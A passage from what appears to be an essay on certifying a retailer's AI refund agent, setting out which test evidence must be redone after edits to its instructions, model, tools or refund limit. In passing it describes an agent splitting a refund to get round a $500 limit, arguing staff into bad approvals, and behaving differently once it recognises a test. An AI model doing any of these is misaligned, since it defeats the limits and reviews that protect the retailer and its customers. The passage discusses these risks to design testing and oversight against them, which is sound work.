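| Corrected typo in the instructions | All four claims, if the screen finds nothing | Read the edit and run the 60-request screen | Use the old text |
| New model | The $500 limit, after one test refund | Small refunds, emails, staff review and responses to refusals | Staff approve every refund |
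| New payment tool | The whole certificate, while the tool is unavailable | Rules for the tool, its recipients and the agent's choice of tools | Remove the tool from the agent's list |
| Limit raised to $2,000 | Results for refunds below $500, after the screen | The new rules, larger refunds and attempted fraud | Keep the $500 limit |

The hash of an agent's instructions changes whether a manager corrects "recipt" to "receipt" or deletes the whole returns policy. Madatha's system adds a measure of text similarity, which is the number of distinct words (or word fragments) that two versions share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For instructions with 200 distinct words, correcting the typo gives 199/201, or 0.990. Adding the word "not" to a sentence gives 200/201, or 0.995, if the word appears nowhere else. The edit that reverses a sentence's meaning therefore counts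 as the smaller change. Madatha acknowledges that the measure doesn't reliably predict behaviour, so a person has to read the edit.

The correction is very unlikely to matter, but Madatha cites research in which trivial formatting differences affected models' responses. The screen takes little effort, so it is worth running anyway. If the agent passes, the assessor can renew the certificate with the new hash. Changing "$50" to "$500" would not count as fixing a typo, because it changes the agent's instructions about what it may do.

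When the retailer switches to a new model, the rule still blocks refunds of $500 or more. But the retailer should send one test refund of $700 through the gateway, because a gateway can miss calls in a new supplier's format. The old results for small refunds and emails no longer count. The assessor needs 300 fresh requests, a new sample of emails and tests of what the model does after a refusal, such as splitting one refund into two. If the retailer uses a model judge, someone must recalibrate it on the new model's proposals. Staff review also needs rechecking, because the new model might argue more persuasively for refunds that staff should reject. The retailer should set the pass mark before it sees the results, as in the FDA's change plans.

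Suppose the refund agent gets a new tool that sends money to a bank account when a customer's original card has expired. Hsu and colleagues divide actions into twelve classes and put payments in an irreversible one. The refund agent arguably belongs in that class already, so an invalidation list that mentions only new classes of action might miss the tool. But the tool creates a new risk because the customer supplies the account number, so the money could go to a thief. The invalidation list should therefore name each tool and where it can send money.

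Cedar would deny the new tool by default, but the tool's description could still influence the model's choices. The retailer should also remove the tool from the list that the model receives until the tests are complete. Yeon and colleagues' tests with larger tool pools don't show how strong this influence would be, because their agent saw only a shortlist. The refund agent would see every tool, so the assessor should repeat the old requests with the new tool present. The $500 limit and the daily cap also have to count payments through both tools together, or the agent could send $450 through each.

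**The higher limit.** Raising the refund limit from $500 to $2,000 changes one number in the rules and nothing in the model, but it may need the most evidence of the four changes. A solver can confirm that the new rule differs from the old one only in allowing refunds from $500 up to just below $2,000. It can't show whether the agent will make those refunds wisely, and the earlier test included no refunds that large that the agent could make alone. The retailer's cap of $1,000 per customer per day would still block many of them, so the cap would have to change too, as would the instructions if they mention the old limit.

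Errors also cost more on larger refunds. If the average small refund is $80, an error rate of 1% costs about 80 cents per refund. If the average large refund is $1,200, the same error rate costs $12. To keep the expected loss at 80 cents, the retailer would need an error rate below about 0.07%. It would take about 4,500 clean runs to support that rate, and few retailers have that many suitable cases. The agent could instead recommend larger refunds while staff continue to decide them, and each decision would add a test case. The retailer might then stop at a limit of $800 if the evidence supports no more.

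### Objections and replies

These rules could require constant retesting. If the retailer changed something every week and staff spent three minutes on each of 300 fresh requests, testing would take 15 hours a week. Linking claims to their dependencies reduces this, because an edit to the email template, for example, doesn't affect the $500 limit. A screen can deal with most small edits. The retailer can also release changes once a month and test them together, although the cause of a failure would then be harder to find. These measures save little time when the model changes, because most of the evidence about the agent's conduct depends on the model. Operators can reduce retesting further by enforcing as many limits as possible with deterministic rules, which don't need new evidence when the model changes.

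Repeated testing also makes it easier to tune an agent to pass. Developers who revise the instructions until the agent handles 300 saved requests have learned mainly about those requests. They can also repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 new requests without a violation, but about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts. The assessor should therefore see the record of every attempt and use new requests for the final test. Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden, rotating set of scenarios for their benchmark, which would serve the same purpose. These measures don't help if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Schoenegger and colleagues mention this possibility, but their protocol assumes it doesn't happen. Random audits of real refunds are a better check, though they find errors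 only after customers have received the money.

The method also relies on a list of dependencies that is probably incomplete. ACCA follows declared links, and Mirto and colleagues point out that agents often fail through interactions between their parts, which tests of separate parts miss. One remedy is to suspend the certificate after any change that nobody has analysed, as the aviation standard DO-330 does for software tools. This is safe but would often stop an agent that still works well. For a refund agent, I would suspend the certificate only after unanalysed changes to the model, tools or permissions, and rely on nightly tests and an expiry date for everything else.

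The last objection is that if the retailer chooses and pays its assessor, a lenient assessor may win more business than a strict one. Hsu and colleagues' highest level of assurance requires an independent assessor's signed report, but a signature doesn't remove this incentive. Published evidence helps more. Schoenegger and colleagues record every test result in a public ledger, so anyone can recompute the bound and challenge a certificate that the results don't support. A retailer could publish refund decisions this way only after removing customers' details. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic, but a lenient assessor could still choose easy requests or accept doubtful staff decisions as correct. A payment company or an insurer could lose money if the certificate were wrong, so having one of them choose the assessor and supply some of the test requests would address the problem more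 directly.
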